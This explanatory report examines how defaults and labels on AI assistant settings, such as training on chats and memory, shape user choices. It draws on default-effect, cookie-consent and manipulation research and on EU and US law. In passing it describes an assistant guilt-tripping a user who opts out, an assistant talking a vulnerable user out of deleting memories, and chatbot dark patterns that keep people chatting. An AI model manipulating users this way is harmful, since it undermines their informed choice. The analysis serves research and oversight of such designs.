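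Researchers can learn about the followers by comparing them with consistent choosers who resemble them. Goldin and Reck tried this with a large American health care and insurance firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. Before the change, 49.1 percent of new employees joined, and afterwards 85.9 percent did. By the same reasoning as above, 63.2 percent were consistent choosers, and 77.7 percent of those preferred to join. Higher-paid employees were more consistent and more likely to prefer joining, so the followers probably wanted the plan less than the consistent choosers did. After matching people by pay, age, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimated that 71 percent of followers preferred to join.

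A different model gave 56 percent, based on the assumption that, among otherwise similar employees, people follow the default when the choice matters little to them. The same records therefore support quite different estimates, depending on the assumed reason people follow defaults. Both estimates favour automatic enrolment because both indicate that most followers want to join. If a company's estimates fell on either side of 50 percent, it would have no clear answer.

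Another way is to make some people less sensitive to the default without changing what they want. For example, a company could give a random half of each group a simpler way to change the setting. In Goldin and Reck's hypothetical figures for this kind of experiment, 45 percent now share when refusing is the default, and 50 percent share when sharing is the default. This means 95 percent now choose consistently, 20 percentage points more than before. The percentage who consistently share has risen by only 5 points, so a quarter of the newly consistent people prefer to share.

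Now 45 percent of customers are known to prefer sharing and 50 percent to prefer refusing, with 5 percent unknown. So at most half of all customers prefer sharing, although 53 percent of the original consistent choosers did. For an AI assistant, the simpler route could be a training switch in the chat menu. Its label would have to stay the same, because new wording might change people's preferences as well as how easily they can act on them.

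Goldin and Reck assume that everyone prefers one option to the other. If users who don't care account for 10 of the 25 percentage points, the two mismatch rates add up to only 15 points.

### A label that misleads under both defaults

The consistency principle is probably the least safe assumption for AI settings. Paul, the invented user, wrongly thinks that memory works only when training is on. He would leave training on if it started on and turn it on if it started off, so he would count as a consistent chooser who prefers sharing, although he may only want memory. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method can't detect a mistake that people make under every frame tested.

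If 10 percent of all users were consistent sharers who had made this mistake and would refuse if they understood the setting, the proportion known to prefer sharing would fall from 40 to 30 percent. The proportion of all users who prefer sharing would then be between 30 and 55 percent instead of between 40 and 65. A larger sample wouldn't reveal the error.

Researchers could look for such mistakes by varying the explanation as well as the default. They would need four groups, pairing each default with either the company's usual label or an accurate description of training. If the range for all users is 40 to 65 percent with the usual label and 30 to 50 percent with the description, some people probably misunderstood the label under both defaults, which researchers would miss if they varied only the default.

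### A default that looks like advice

The first assumption fails for users who take the default as the company's advice, because their preference depends on the default. A user who knows little about memory might sincerely prefer whichever setting is the default.

Goldin and Reck doubted that this explained much of the pension result. Employees who hadn't been subject to automatic enrolment might have moved their contributions to the new default rate if they had seen it as advice, but they didn't. An AI company could similarly check whether existing users change a setting after learning that new users get a different default.

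A more direct test would send everyone a short message about their setting and tell a random half that its starting value was picked by chance, and so was not a recommendation. Everyone needs a message because any message about a setting might prompt people to change it. If the gap between the defaults is 25 points with the ordinary message and 15 points among people told about the chance assignment, many of the people who kept the default had probably been treating it as a recommendation.

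Choices about memory also become harder to compare over time. After a month, users who started with memory on have saved memories to lose, while the others have none, so the two groups are no longer choosing between the same things. Researchers could compare choices in the first few days, before many memories have built up. This problem is smaller for the training setting.

### Users who reject whatever is preselected

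Monotonicity fails if some people choose sharing only when it isn't the default. Goldin and Reck call them frame-defiers. A user who distrusts AI companies isn't necessarily a defier. If she turns sharing off when it's on by default, she would most likely leave it off when it's off by default, which would make her a consistent chooser. Defiers seem more likely for personality settings, where some people enjoy changing a product's defaults.

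A small number of defiers has a limited effect on the estimates. A defier looks like a consistent sharer under one default and a consistent refuser under the other. If a share d of users are defiers, the range for all users widens from 40–65 percent to (40 − d)–(65 + d) percent. With 5 percent defiers, it is 35 to 70 percent. With no assumption about the number of defiers, it is 5 to 100 percent, which is almost useless. The 53 percent for consistent choosers becomes a minimum, because including defiers moves that figure closer to one half.

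Researchers can check whether any subgroup, such as users under 25 or people who change many settings, shares less when sharing is the default. Such a result would prove that some people are defiers, but a subgroup could also contain defiers without showing it if default followers outnumber them. Showing the same people both defaults would identify defiers directly, but the first default might affect how they respond to the second.

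### Comparisons without random assignment

Companies already use different defaults in different places, as with ChatGPT's saved memories in the EU. But a difference between European and American users might come from attitudes to privacy or the law rather than the default. It is usually better to compare users who joined before and after the default changed. Goldin and Reck did this with the pension plan, where employees hired before and after the change had similar characteristics. But an assistant can change a lot in a few months, so later users may be choosing settings for a different product.

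Random assignment avoids these problems, but only if researchers keep track of everyone they assigned. If people close their accounts because they are annoyed that training is on, the users who remain in that group will look keener on sharing than the original group was.

### When a person's choices conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, judge what is better for a person by her choices alone, so they avoid the question of what the default followers really prefer. Roughly, x is better than y for her if she never chooses y when x is available. They treat a default as an "ancillary condition", roughly their term for a frame.

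By this standard, sharing is better for people who share under both defaults, and refusing is better for people who refuse under both. For those who follow the default, neither option is better. Bernheim and Rangel think we should respect people's choices when those choices are consistent and accept the ambiguity when they conflict.

Goldin and Reck object to Bernheim and Rangel's approach because researchers usually see each person under only one default, so they can't tell whose choices would change under another. They also object that the approach gives no information about the preferences of people whose choices depend on the default. Bernheim and Rangel could reply that they avoid conclusions the data don't support, whereas estimating the preferences of people who follow the default requires further assumptions about why they follow it.

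Bernheim and Rangel's approach is more useful when one of the choices is a mistake, because it lets researchers exclude situations that confuse or manipulate people. If a user leaves training on because she misread the label, then turns it off after reading an accurate explanation, researchers have good reason to disregard her first choice. They have no similar reason if both screens have the same clear text and differ only in the starting value. Bernheim and Rangel also warn against counting which option she picks more often, since an unusual presentation may be the only one she understands.

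Which approach is better depends on the user. Someone who has been meaning for months to turn training off has a preference, so calling her case ambiguous would hide a mismatch. But there may be no further preference to discover in a user who keeps the default and would be equally content either way. Researchers can report the range for all users, then use interviews or reminders to find out how many of those who keep the default are of each kind.

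### Six cookie banners in everyday browsing

In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) tested how people respond to consent designs on real websites. Their final sample was 563 American adults who had installed a browser extension that showed cookie banners. Participants first visited 20 websites the researchers had picked, then browsed as usual for a week. Each time a banner appeared on a new website, the extension chose one of six designs at random. It passed the person's answer to the website whenever it could, so the choices had real consequences.

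With the neutral design, which had buttons for settings, accepting all and rejecting all, people accepted 65 percent of the time on the assigned websites and 61 percent in everyday browsing. The table shows how the other designs changed the everyday acceptance rate, in percentage points. Changes smaller than 2 points were not statistically significant.

| Design | Accept all | Reject all | Close the banner |
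|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| Reject button hidden behind settings | +5.4 | −9.4 | +1.9 |
| Accept button hidden behind settings | −42.7 | +8.6 | +30.2 |
| Accept button first | +3.8 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| Accept button first, others grey | +3.1 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| Reject button first | +0.4 | +2.0 | −2.3 |

Hiding an option had a much larger effect than changing its position or colour. On the assigned websites, hiding the reject button cut refusals by 17.8 percentage points, from 24 percent, while putting the accept button first made no significant difference. Also greying out the other buttons had no detectable additional effect. These results don't show whether any of the designs is manipulative.

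Finding a hidden option took about four extra seconds. When the accept button was hidden, cookie acceptance fell from 61 to about 18 percent. Evidently, many people who accept cookies don't care enough to take four extra seconds to do it, or don't realise they still can.

Goldin and Reck's reasoning gives a rough estimate of how many choices depended on the design. People accepted about 66 percent of the time when the reject button was hidden and 18 percent when the accept button was hidden. If there were no defiers (people who would accept only when the accept button was hidden), 18 percent of choices would be acceptance under both designs, 34 percent would be something else under both, and 48 percent would depend on which button was hidden. Because the design affected so many choices, the range for how often people prefer to accept is too wide to be much help, and the neutral design is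 the best evidence available.

Even the neutral figure applies only to a screen with two equally easy buttons. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), an earlier field study, concluded that fewer than 0.1 percent of users would actively consent to third-party cookies if websites followed the EU's principles of protecting data by default and asking about each purpose separately.

### What people thought closing the banner did

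Farronato and colleagues also asked participants what happens when they close a banner without choosing, and 52.2 percent thought this rejected cookies, while 21.7 percent thought it accepted them. American websites normally collect cookies in this case, so most people were wrong. Closing the banner was the second most common response in everyday browsing, and some people who did it thought they were refusing cookies.

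Counting a closed banner as acceptance would therefore misrepresent many people's intentions. After sorting these cases by what people believed, Farronato and colleagues estimated that participants meant to accept about 62 percent of the time and refuse about 30 percent in everyday browsing. The figures for the assigned websites were nearly the same, although people closed far fewer banners there.

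### Why accepting by default came out ahead

To compare policies, Farronato and colleagues built a model with three types of user. Acceptors (45 percent) like sharing, rejectors (18 percent) strongly dislike it, and discerners (37 percent) mildly like it but are more willing to customise. They used the model to estimate how much each type gains or loses from each option, then converted this into dollars using the time people spend on an extra click and their income. The dollar figures are meaningful only as differences between policies.

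| Policy, in dollars per user per week | Average | Acceptors | Rejectors | Discerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US practice: reject button hidden, closing accepts | 2.03 | 2.69 | −2.63 | 3.43 |
| Neutral banner, closing refuses | 2.58 | 2.66 | 0.91 | 3.28 |
| Neutral banner, closing accepts | 2.65 | 2.92 | −0.12 | 3.63 |
| Neutral banner, closing accepts and everyone knows it | 2.89 | 3.10 | 0.60 | 3.73 |
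| One choice for the whole browser | 6.63 | 6.94 | 5.03 | 7.01 |

Among policies that ask at every website, the best was a neutral banner that accepts cookies when people close it. Acceptors and discerners make up 82 percent of users, and on average they prefer to share, so acceptance usually gives them what they want when they close a banner. A later version of the study, Lin (2026), in *Designing Consent*, describes this policy as defaulting people to what the majority prefers.

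But accepting by default is only 7 cents a week better than refusing by default. Acceptors gain 26 cents from it and discerners gain 35, while rejectors lose $1.03. If rejectors made up about 23 percent of users instead of 18, and the gains and losses for each type stayed the same, the two defaults would be equally good. The table has no figure for a refusing default that everyone understands, so it doesn't show which default would be better if people knew what closing did.

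The result also depends on treating informed choices on the neutral banner as a guide to what is good for people. Jin (2026), an economist who discussed the study at the US Federal Trade Commission, asked whether 61 to 65 percent acceptance was too high, given how worried people say they are about privacy. She suggested that people might accept cookies because they fear losing convenience. If they wrongly think that a website won't work without cookies, they will accept under every design, and their mistake will appear in the model as a preference. Farronato and colleagues reply that most participants had a basic understanding of cookies, and that fewer than 4 percent were unsure what cookies do. But people can know what cookies do without knowing what happens when they refuse them, and Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that more information could change people's choices.

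The paper's description of its model also swaps the survey results, giving 52 percent as the share of people who think closing means accepting. This is probably a slip in the text, because the estimate that people meant to accept 62 percent of the time fits the original survey figures. If the calculations used the swapped figures, though, the dollar estimates would be wrong.

The sample may matter less than expected. Lin reports a follow-up survey in which American and European respondents had similar views on the importance of privacy and on consent designs. But the Europeans only gave their opinions of the designs and didn't make actual cookie choices, so the survey doesn't confirm that most of them would accept cookies.

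### From cookies to training on chats

The largest gains came from asking people once for the whole browser, mainly because they no longer spent time on banners. AI assistants already use one switch for every chat, so their users have little of this time left to save. The comparison of defaults is more relevant to AI assistants, but it is the less certain part of the result.

Cookie preferences may be a poor guide to preferences about training. Farronato and colleagues found that people were less willing to accept cookies on adult, political and government websites than on shopping websites, which suggests they share less when information is sensitive. Users tell assistants about their illnesses and divorces, so more than 23 percent of users could easily be rejectors. On the other hand, a user who worries about training can opt out of it once, whereas a rejector in the cookie study had to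 refuse on every website.

A company that wants to justify leaving training on by default would therefore need its own experiment. It would also need to measure how strongly people feel about the setting, because a default that suits most people who follow it can still do more harm than good if the rest feel much more strongly.

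## Evidence that a settings design manipulated its users

When a default leaves many users with a setting they don't want, the company may have manipulated them, or they may have understood the switch and never got round to changing it. The mismatch rate can be the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires evidence about how the design worked and a definition of manipulation. Philosophers disagree about that definition.

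### Three accounts of manipulation

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) define manipulation as influence that covertly subverts another person's power to decide. They contrast it with persuasion, which openly offers reasons or incentives, and with coercion, which leaves a person aware that she has no acceptable alternative. Their later article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions.

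One difficulty is that some manipulation isn't hidden. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) lists making someone feel guilty about her preference as a tactic people use when reasons have failed. An assistant that responds to an opt-out with "So you don't want to help other patients?" is using this tactic openly.

The philosopher Robert Noggle argued in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that a manipulator uses a person's beliefs, desires and emotions as levers to lead her away from certain ideals. For example, beliefs should be true and concern what matters to the decision, and desires should fit what she thinks she has reason to do. The relevant ideals are the ones the manipulator accepts for her, so manipulation has to be intentional, as lying does. On this view, a company that sincerely thinks a misleading label is accurate has made a mistake but hasn't manipulated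 anyone.

Sunstein counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. A standard objection involves a politician who quotes the Bible only so that religious voters will think he shares their faith. He seems to manipulate them even if they reason carefully from that belief, and his plan depends on their reasoning.

### One switch with three labels

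The accounts are easier to compare using a single setting. Suppose an assistant shows a training switch at sign-up that is on by default and can be turned off with one tap. In the first version, the switch is labeled "Use my chats to train future models". In the second, it is labeled "Keep my chats", and people who want their chat history leave it on.

In the third case, a well-meaning designer who dislikes training has labelled the training setting "Let strangers read my chats". Suppose the label is false. Most users turn the setting off in alarm. Suppose also that nearly all of them would want training off if they understood it and thought about it.

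| Account | Clear label | "Keep my chats" | "Let strangers read my chats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Leading people away from ideals | Only if the company hopes users will overlook something relevant | Yes, if the company knows the label misleads | Yes, if the designer knows the label misleads |
| Bypassing reflection | To some extent, for users who keep the default without thinking | Probably, since users think about the wrong question | Probably, for the same reason |

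Whether a clearly labelled switch manipulates users is disputed, because they can see it but may not realise that preselection makes them more likely to leave it on. If that makes the influence hidden, nearly every effective default is manipulative, including the automatic pension enrolment that Edna was glad of. This seems too broad. Arad and Rubinstein (2018) report in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies* that Sunstein argues most nudges aren't manipulative. The charge of manipulation is more plausible if the company relies on people not looking, for example by putting a well-labelled switch on a page that few of them open.

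The third label gives users the setting they would want on reflection, yet all three accounts can count it as manipulation, because none of them depends on which setting the user ends up with. The clear label could leave thousands of people with a setting they don't want without manipulating any of them. A high mismatch rate is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, although it matters a great deal to whether the design did harm.

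### Four separate claims

The accusation that a design manipulated its users usually combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The design changed what users chose | Random groups with different designs end up with different settings | Large groups end up with nearly the same settings |
| It moved them away from their considered preferences | Fewer people choose the setting once they are informed, and they give the same answer later | Informed users choose about as often as everyone else, or turn down a real offer to switch |
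| It worked through false belief, obstruction or inattention | Users misdescribe the switch, and the effect shrinks when the company corrects the label or removes a step | Users describe the switch correctly and still keep it |
| The company knew this or intended it | Test results, complaints and internal messages | Nobody had tested the design, or the company changed it on learning of the problem |

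For the second claim, researchers should collect the informed answers from people who never saw the suspect design, because it can still influence people after they leave the screen.

The hidden-influence account requires the first claim, because a design that influences nobody can't be a hidden influence. Noggle's account doesn't require it, because it covers attempts as well as successes. On his account, a company that writes a false label to confuse people has acted manipulatively even if they all see through it. No account requires the second claim.

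All three accounts need some form of the third claim, but obstruction fits them poorly. A user who has to open four menus to turn off training knows that something is in her way. Nobody has deceived her, and she may be thinking carefully about whether to give up. Yet in Farronato and colleagues' cookie experiment, hiding an option affected choices much more than moving or recolouring it did. The definition of deceptive design used for interfaces includes obstruction and pressure, and it is probably the better guide here, even if some philosophers would call such designs unfair or coercive rather than manipulative.

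Noggle's account clearly requires the fourth claim. Susser and colleagues write of "targeting" weaknesses, which also suggests a purpose. A failure to engage reflection, however, can depend largely on the design.

Intent is hard to infer from who benefits. A company that gains from default-on training may honestly believe that most users are happy to help. It may also adopt a misleading label without anyone intending to mislead. Suppose its software tests 20 labels and automatically keeps the one that leaves the most people with training on. If that label wins because people misread it, the company has selected a misleading label without knowing it, and won't know until someone investigates why it won.

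### What a 20-point excess proves

Suppose a company randomly assigns 3,000 new users to three equal groups. The first two groups see a training setting labeled "Keep my chats", which is on by default for the first group and off by default for the second. The third group reads a neutral explanation of training and has to choose whether to allow it, with nothing preselected. A month later, 65 percent of the first group have training on, compared with 40 percent of the second and 45 percent of the third.

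The 25-point gap between the first two groups shows that the default changed people's final settings. The evidence for the second claim is that the first group's rate was 20 points higher than the informed group's. Because the groups were alike at the start, about 45 percent of the first group would have chosen training if they had read the explanation and had to answer. So at least 20 percent of the first group have training on but would have refused it under those conditions. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error is about 4 points.

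The mismatch rate is 20 percent if everyone with training off would still decline it once informed. It would be higher if some of them would accept it, but few are likely to have turned off something they wanted.

The same reasoning gives 5 percent for the second group, but it is less reliable there because someone who wants her chat history might well turn on a switch called "Keep my chats" without wanting her chats used for training.

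The excess doesn't show how the design worked. It could have come from a clearly labelled switch that people kept meaning to turn off. The third group also differed from the first in two ways, since its members received an explanation and had to make a choice. Either could account for the 20 points.

Checking users' beliefs helps to separate these possibilities. In the first group, 650 people have training turned on, and researchers ask them what they think the switch does. The researchers then give everyone in that group the neutral explanation and an equally easy choice between on and off.

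| What the user thought | Had training on | Turned it off once informed |
|---|---|---|
| The switch saves my chat history | 250 | 130 |
| The switch allows training | 280 | 20 |
| I didn't know there was a switch | 120 | 60 |
| Total | 650 | 210 |

Ten of the other 350 people turn training on, so 450 end up with it on, the same share as in the third group.

Of the 210 people who turned training off, 130 had misunderstood the switch, 60 hadn't noticed it, and only 20 had known what it did and left it alone. This is good evidence for the third claim. If nearly all 210 had described the switch correctly, the excess would have been the same size, but inertia would have been a much better explanation for it than manipulation.

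The other 120 people who had misunderstood the switch kept training turned on after learning the truth. Their misunderstanding hadn't given them a setting they didn't want, so counting only mismatches would leave them out.

The label may not have caused all these false beliefs, since people already confuse training with memory and chat history. To measure the label's effect, the company needs a fourth group with training on by default and an accurate label. If 57 percent of that group have training on, and far fewer people think the switch saves their history, then the misleading label added 8 points. The remaining 12 come from the default itself, inattention and mistaken beliefs users already held.

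These figures don't show what the company knew when it wrote the label. But if it received them in March and was still using the same wording in June, it could hardly say that it kept the label without knowing what they showed.

### Do people feel manipulated?

Experiments on defaults suggest that most users would say no if asked whether the design manipulated them, although none of these experiments involved AI settings.

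Three online experiments, with 2,083 people in total, compared choices made with one option preselected to choices made with nothing preselected. In the first two, people imagined moving into an apartment and chose between standard and environmentally friendly versions of ten appliances. In the third, participants could keep a 20-cent bonus or give it to hurricane relief. The share who donated was 44 percent when donating was preselected, 36 percent when nothing was preselected, and 26 percent when keeping the bonus was preselected.

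Yet people in all three groups rated their autonomy at about 7.9 on a nine-point scale. Across the experiments, people with a preselected green or charitable option felt no less autonomous than those who had to choose without one. Some participants read beforehand that the format could affect their choice, and in which direction. In the third experiment, this lowered felt autonomy by only 0.15 points. People did rate the preselected donation as slightly more threatening to their freedom of choice, at an average of 2.95 out of nine compared with 2.55 when nothing was preselected.

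People expect to mind a default more than they actually do. In *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021) asked people whether they would fill in a longer questionnaire for no extra pay, and preselected "yes" for some of them. In the largest study, with 1,322 participants, those who only imagined being asked expected the default to reduce their autonomy, but only when the researchers had explained how it worked. Those who were actually asked felt no less autonomous with the default, whether or not it was explained.

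On the more favourable reading, these defaults didn't manipulate anyone, because people noticed the preselected option, perhaps took it as a suggestion, and then accepted or rejected it. The results for people who knew about the default support this. If each person can judge her own autonomy, the question of whether the defaults were manipulative is largely settled.

On the other reading, people tend to see their actions as their own, so they would give the same ratings whether or not someone had manipulated them. If manipulation is hidden influence, we should expect its victims to feel free. In Wu's choice-blindness study, for example, people defended answers they had rejected.

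The data are more compatible with the second reading than the averages suggest. In the donation experiment, the choice of default changed the donation rate by about 18 percentage points, so it may have made no difference to most people. If the people it did affect had felt almost one point less autonomous, the group's average would have fallen by less than 0.2 points, which the experiment could easily have missed.

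The first experiment also excluded anyone who couldn't say how the choice had been laid out. This left 60 people in the group with green appliances preselected and 115 in each of the others. A hidden influence would work best on the people who were dropped for not noticing the default.

The causes were also appealing. Someone who doesn't resent a nudge towards hurricane relief might resent one that gives a company her medical questions. Arad and Rubinstein found that between 28 and 53 percent of students in Germany, Israel and the United States disliked a government nudge, depending on the country and on whether the nudge was a default savings rate or background music that encouraged healthy eating. Worries about manipulation seemed to explain much of the opposition. But students in Israel and the United States objected less to a healthy-eating nudge if it came from employers, so their objections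 depended partly on who was nudging them. A user who says that an AI company manipulated her may likewise be expressing distrust of the company more than a complaint about the setting.

Even a perfect measure of autonomy might not show whether a settings design manipulated its users. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

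Whether users feel free or manipulated is therefore weak evidence of whether they were manipulated. Researchers would learn more by giving users the facts before asking them about the design. In the invented case, they could tell people that the default raised the share of users with training on by 25 percentage points, and that more than a third of those who had it on thought the switch saved their history. They could then ask whether this was an acceptable way to get people's chats. Users would then at least be judging the design rather than reporting what they could detect in their own minds.

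### Effect, intent and harm in law

Four legal tests often come up in arguments about deceptive design. They differ in whether they require an effect on users, intent or harm.

| Test | Effect on users | Intent | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | The interface deceives or manipulates users, or materially impairs free and informed decisions | Not required | Not required |
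| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A person takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken | The technique must be subliminal or "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
| California's dark-pattern rule | The interface substantially subverts or impairs autonomy, decision-making or choice | Not decisive, but relevant | Not required |
| The US case against Amazon Prime | Customers did not give informed consent, or had no simple way to cancel | Not required for a violation, but knowledge matters for civil penalties | Not required under the subscription law |

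The AI Act's test, which has applied since February 2025, is the hardest to meet. It requires significant harm, as well as either the objective or the effect of distorting someone's behaviour. If a user leaves training on because of a bad label, a court may not find significant harm. The test also concerns techniques that an AI system deploys, so an ordinary settings page probably falls outside it. It would more naturally apply to an assistant that talked a vulnerable user out of deleting her memories.

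Article 25 of the Digital Services Act is much easier to satisfy, but it covers only online platforms, roughly services that store users' content and spread it to the public. A private chat with an assistant doesn't obviously do that. Treating ChatGPT's web search as a search engine wouldn't bring it under the article, which doesn't apply to search engines. An assistant inside a social network, such as Grok on X, is more likely to be covered.

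Article 25 also doesn't apply where EU data protection or consumer law already covers the practice. A dispute about training on chats would therefore often be decided under data protection law, under which consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A company that relies on another legal basis for training doesn't need consent.

California's rule can apply to AI companies large enough to fall under the state's privacy act. Under the rule, agreement obtained through a dark pattern doesn't count as consent, and a company that knows about a harmful design and leaves it in place is in a worse legal position than one that doesn't know. But the act mainly gives people a right to opt out of the sale and sharing of their data. A company that trains its models on its own users' chats may not be selling or sharing data, so the rule applies more clearly to advertising opt-outs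 than to the training switch.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Amazon in 2023 over how people joined and left its Prime subscription. Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025. The FTC had obtained internal messages in which staff discussed customers ending up with subscriptions they hadn't wanted. The fourth claim requires this sort of evidence, which users' settings can't provide. The subscription law behind much of the case would cover a paid ChatGPT plan but not a free memory switch. The FTC's general power over unfair and deceptive practices is broader. A label can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to them, whatever the company intended. To prove that a practice is unfair, however, the FTC must show substantial injury.

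None of these tests explicitly refers to what users would want on reflection. The AI Act comes close by referring to a decision that someone would not otherwise have taken, but that decision may be better than the one they would have made. In the invented case, the belief check and the accurately labelled group would probably matter more to a regulator than the 20-point excess, because they show that the wording misled people.

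Regulators often judge designs without evidence of how those designs affect users. *Two Worlds Apart!* (Bielova, Santos and Gray, 2023) compared official European guidelines on cookie banners with 11 user studies and found that the two rarely influenced one another. Regulators recommended some designs that nobody had tested on users and had not considered some that researchers had tested.

### Inspecting the screens

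Two American advocacy groups published reports in May 2026 that apply the idea of deceptive design to AI companies. Neither tested users.

*Good Luck Opting Out* (Kraczon and Sherman, 2026), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), examines how people can stop companies from selling or sharing their personal data. Kraczon and Sherman drew up criteria from research, FTC guidance, state laws and their own experience. Each of them separately went through the opt-out process at 38 companies in a private browser window, stopping just before submitting the request, and then they compared notes. They found eight kinds of manipulative design. The table shows four of them for the AI companies and products they reviewed.

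| Problem | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's Gemini | Meta's Llama | Mistral AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clear link from the homepage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No clear link from the privacy policy | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several separate forms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Login required | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The four companies that preselected options in their opt-out process were ride-hailing and dating services (Uber, Lyft, Grindr and Bumble), not AI developers. OpenAI's form offered to remove personal information from ChatGPT's responses, which would not by itself stop the company from sharing it. Kraczon and Sherman also faulted OpenAI for not saying plainly that personal data it had already scraped for training might stay in its systems.

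Some of the report's counts are loose. Its 38 entries cover 36 companies, because Google and Meta each appear twice, once as social media companies and once for their AI products. The report counts Anthropic among the companies that require several forms, but also says that Anthropic has no opt-out form and sends people to their privacy settings, cookie choices and browser signals instead. Using those separate controls may well be tedious, but it is a different problem from having to fill in several forms.

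More importantly, the audit examined the sale and sharing of data, not the use of chats for training, so it can't show whether ChatGPT's or Claude's training switch is deceptive. Because the reviewers used a private browser window, they also couldn't see the settings that users see after logging in. OpenAI replied that it offers straightforward controls inside its apps, according to The Indian Express, though it acknowledged sharing limited data with marketing partners. Amazon, which the audit criticised for having no specific opt-out, said that it doesn't sell customers' personal information. If that is true, there was no sale to opt out of, but the reviewers couldn't have learned this by inspecting Amazon's forms.

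The audit's strongest evidence is of obstruction. Kraczon said in Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Meta Make it Hard for Users to Stop Data Sales* (2026) that some companies seemed to have no opt-out process, even though two researchers were "looking really hard" for one. If specialists can't find a form, most other people presumably won't either. But the audit doesn't show how many people tried to opt out, how many gave up, or how many would have opted out if the form had been easy to find.

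Kraczon and Sherman go too far when they conclude that any manipulative design in an opt-out process violates state law. In California, at least, the test is whether the interface substantially impaired people's choices, which Kraczon and Sherman didn't measure.

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), written for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), lists 37 deceptive designs that could apply to chatbots, with examples. The list is drawn from earlier research on websites, games and other technology, and is closer to a catalogue than an audit. It includes patterns whether or not anyone intended them, partly because a chatbot's replies can mislead people in ways its designers didn't plan. This makes sense for a catalogue meant to improve design, but it doesn't address the fourth claim.

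Joshi and colleagues list training that is on by default under "Bad Defaults". They reason that the control is often hidden and that some users are probably unaware of it, so many may be agreeing to wider use of their data than they would prefer. This is plausible, and several surveys of other settings are consistent with it, but the argument combines the first three claims, and their report has no evidence from users for any of them. Another example is a ChatGPT pop-up that suggests taking a break. The button to keep chatting is large and black, while the option to leave is small, plain text reading "This was helpful". The imbalance is visible in the design, but an experiment would be needed to show whether it keeps people chatting.

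The catalogue's examples come from news reports, earlier studies and the researchers' own conversations with chatbots. The researchers describe these examples as illustrations of how a pattern can appear. For a few patterns, such as making people pay to avoid losing their stored memories, they say that nobody has yet observed a case. The catalogue therefore can't support Luria's broad statement, reported in 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots*, that dark patterns shape how people interact with all the major chatbots.

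Auditors also can't tell what happens after a click just by looking at the screens. Joshi and colleagues mention a researcher who reported losing two years of work after turning off ChatGPT's "data consent" option. OpenAI now tells users that turning training off leaves their history intact. To check such a statement, auditors would have to change the setting on a test account and see whether anything disappears. Kraczon and Sherman stopped before submitting any requests, so they couldn't tell whether the companies honoured such requests.

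Auditors could also ask 200 ordinary users to turn off training in their own assistant, or in a test account if they want to keep training on, and record how many succeed, how long they take and what they think they have changed. A random half could use a version of the page without the suspected deceptive pattern. If 90 percent succeed on that page and 60 percent on the original, the pattern makes opting out harder. If the two groups do equally well, the pattern probably didn't keep many people from opting out.
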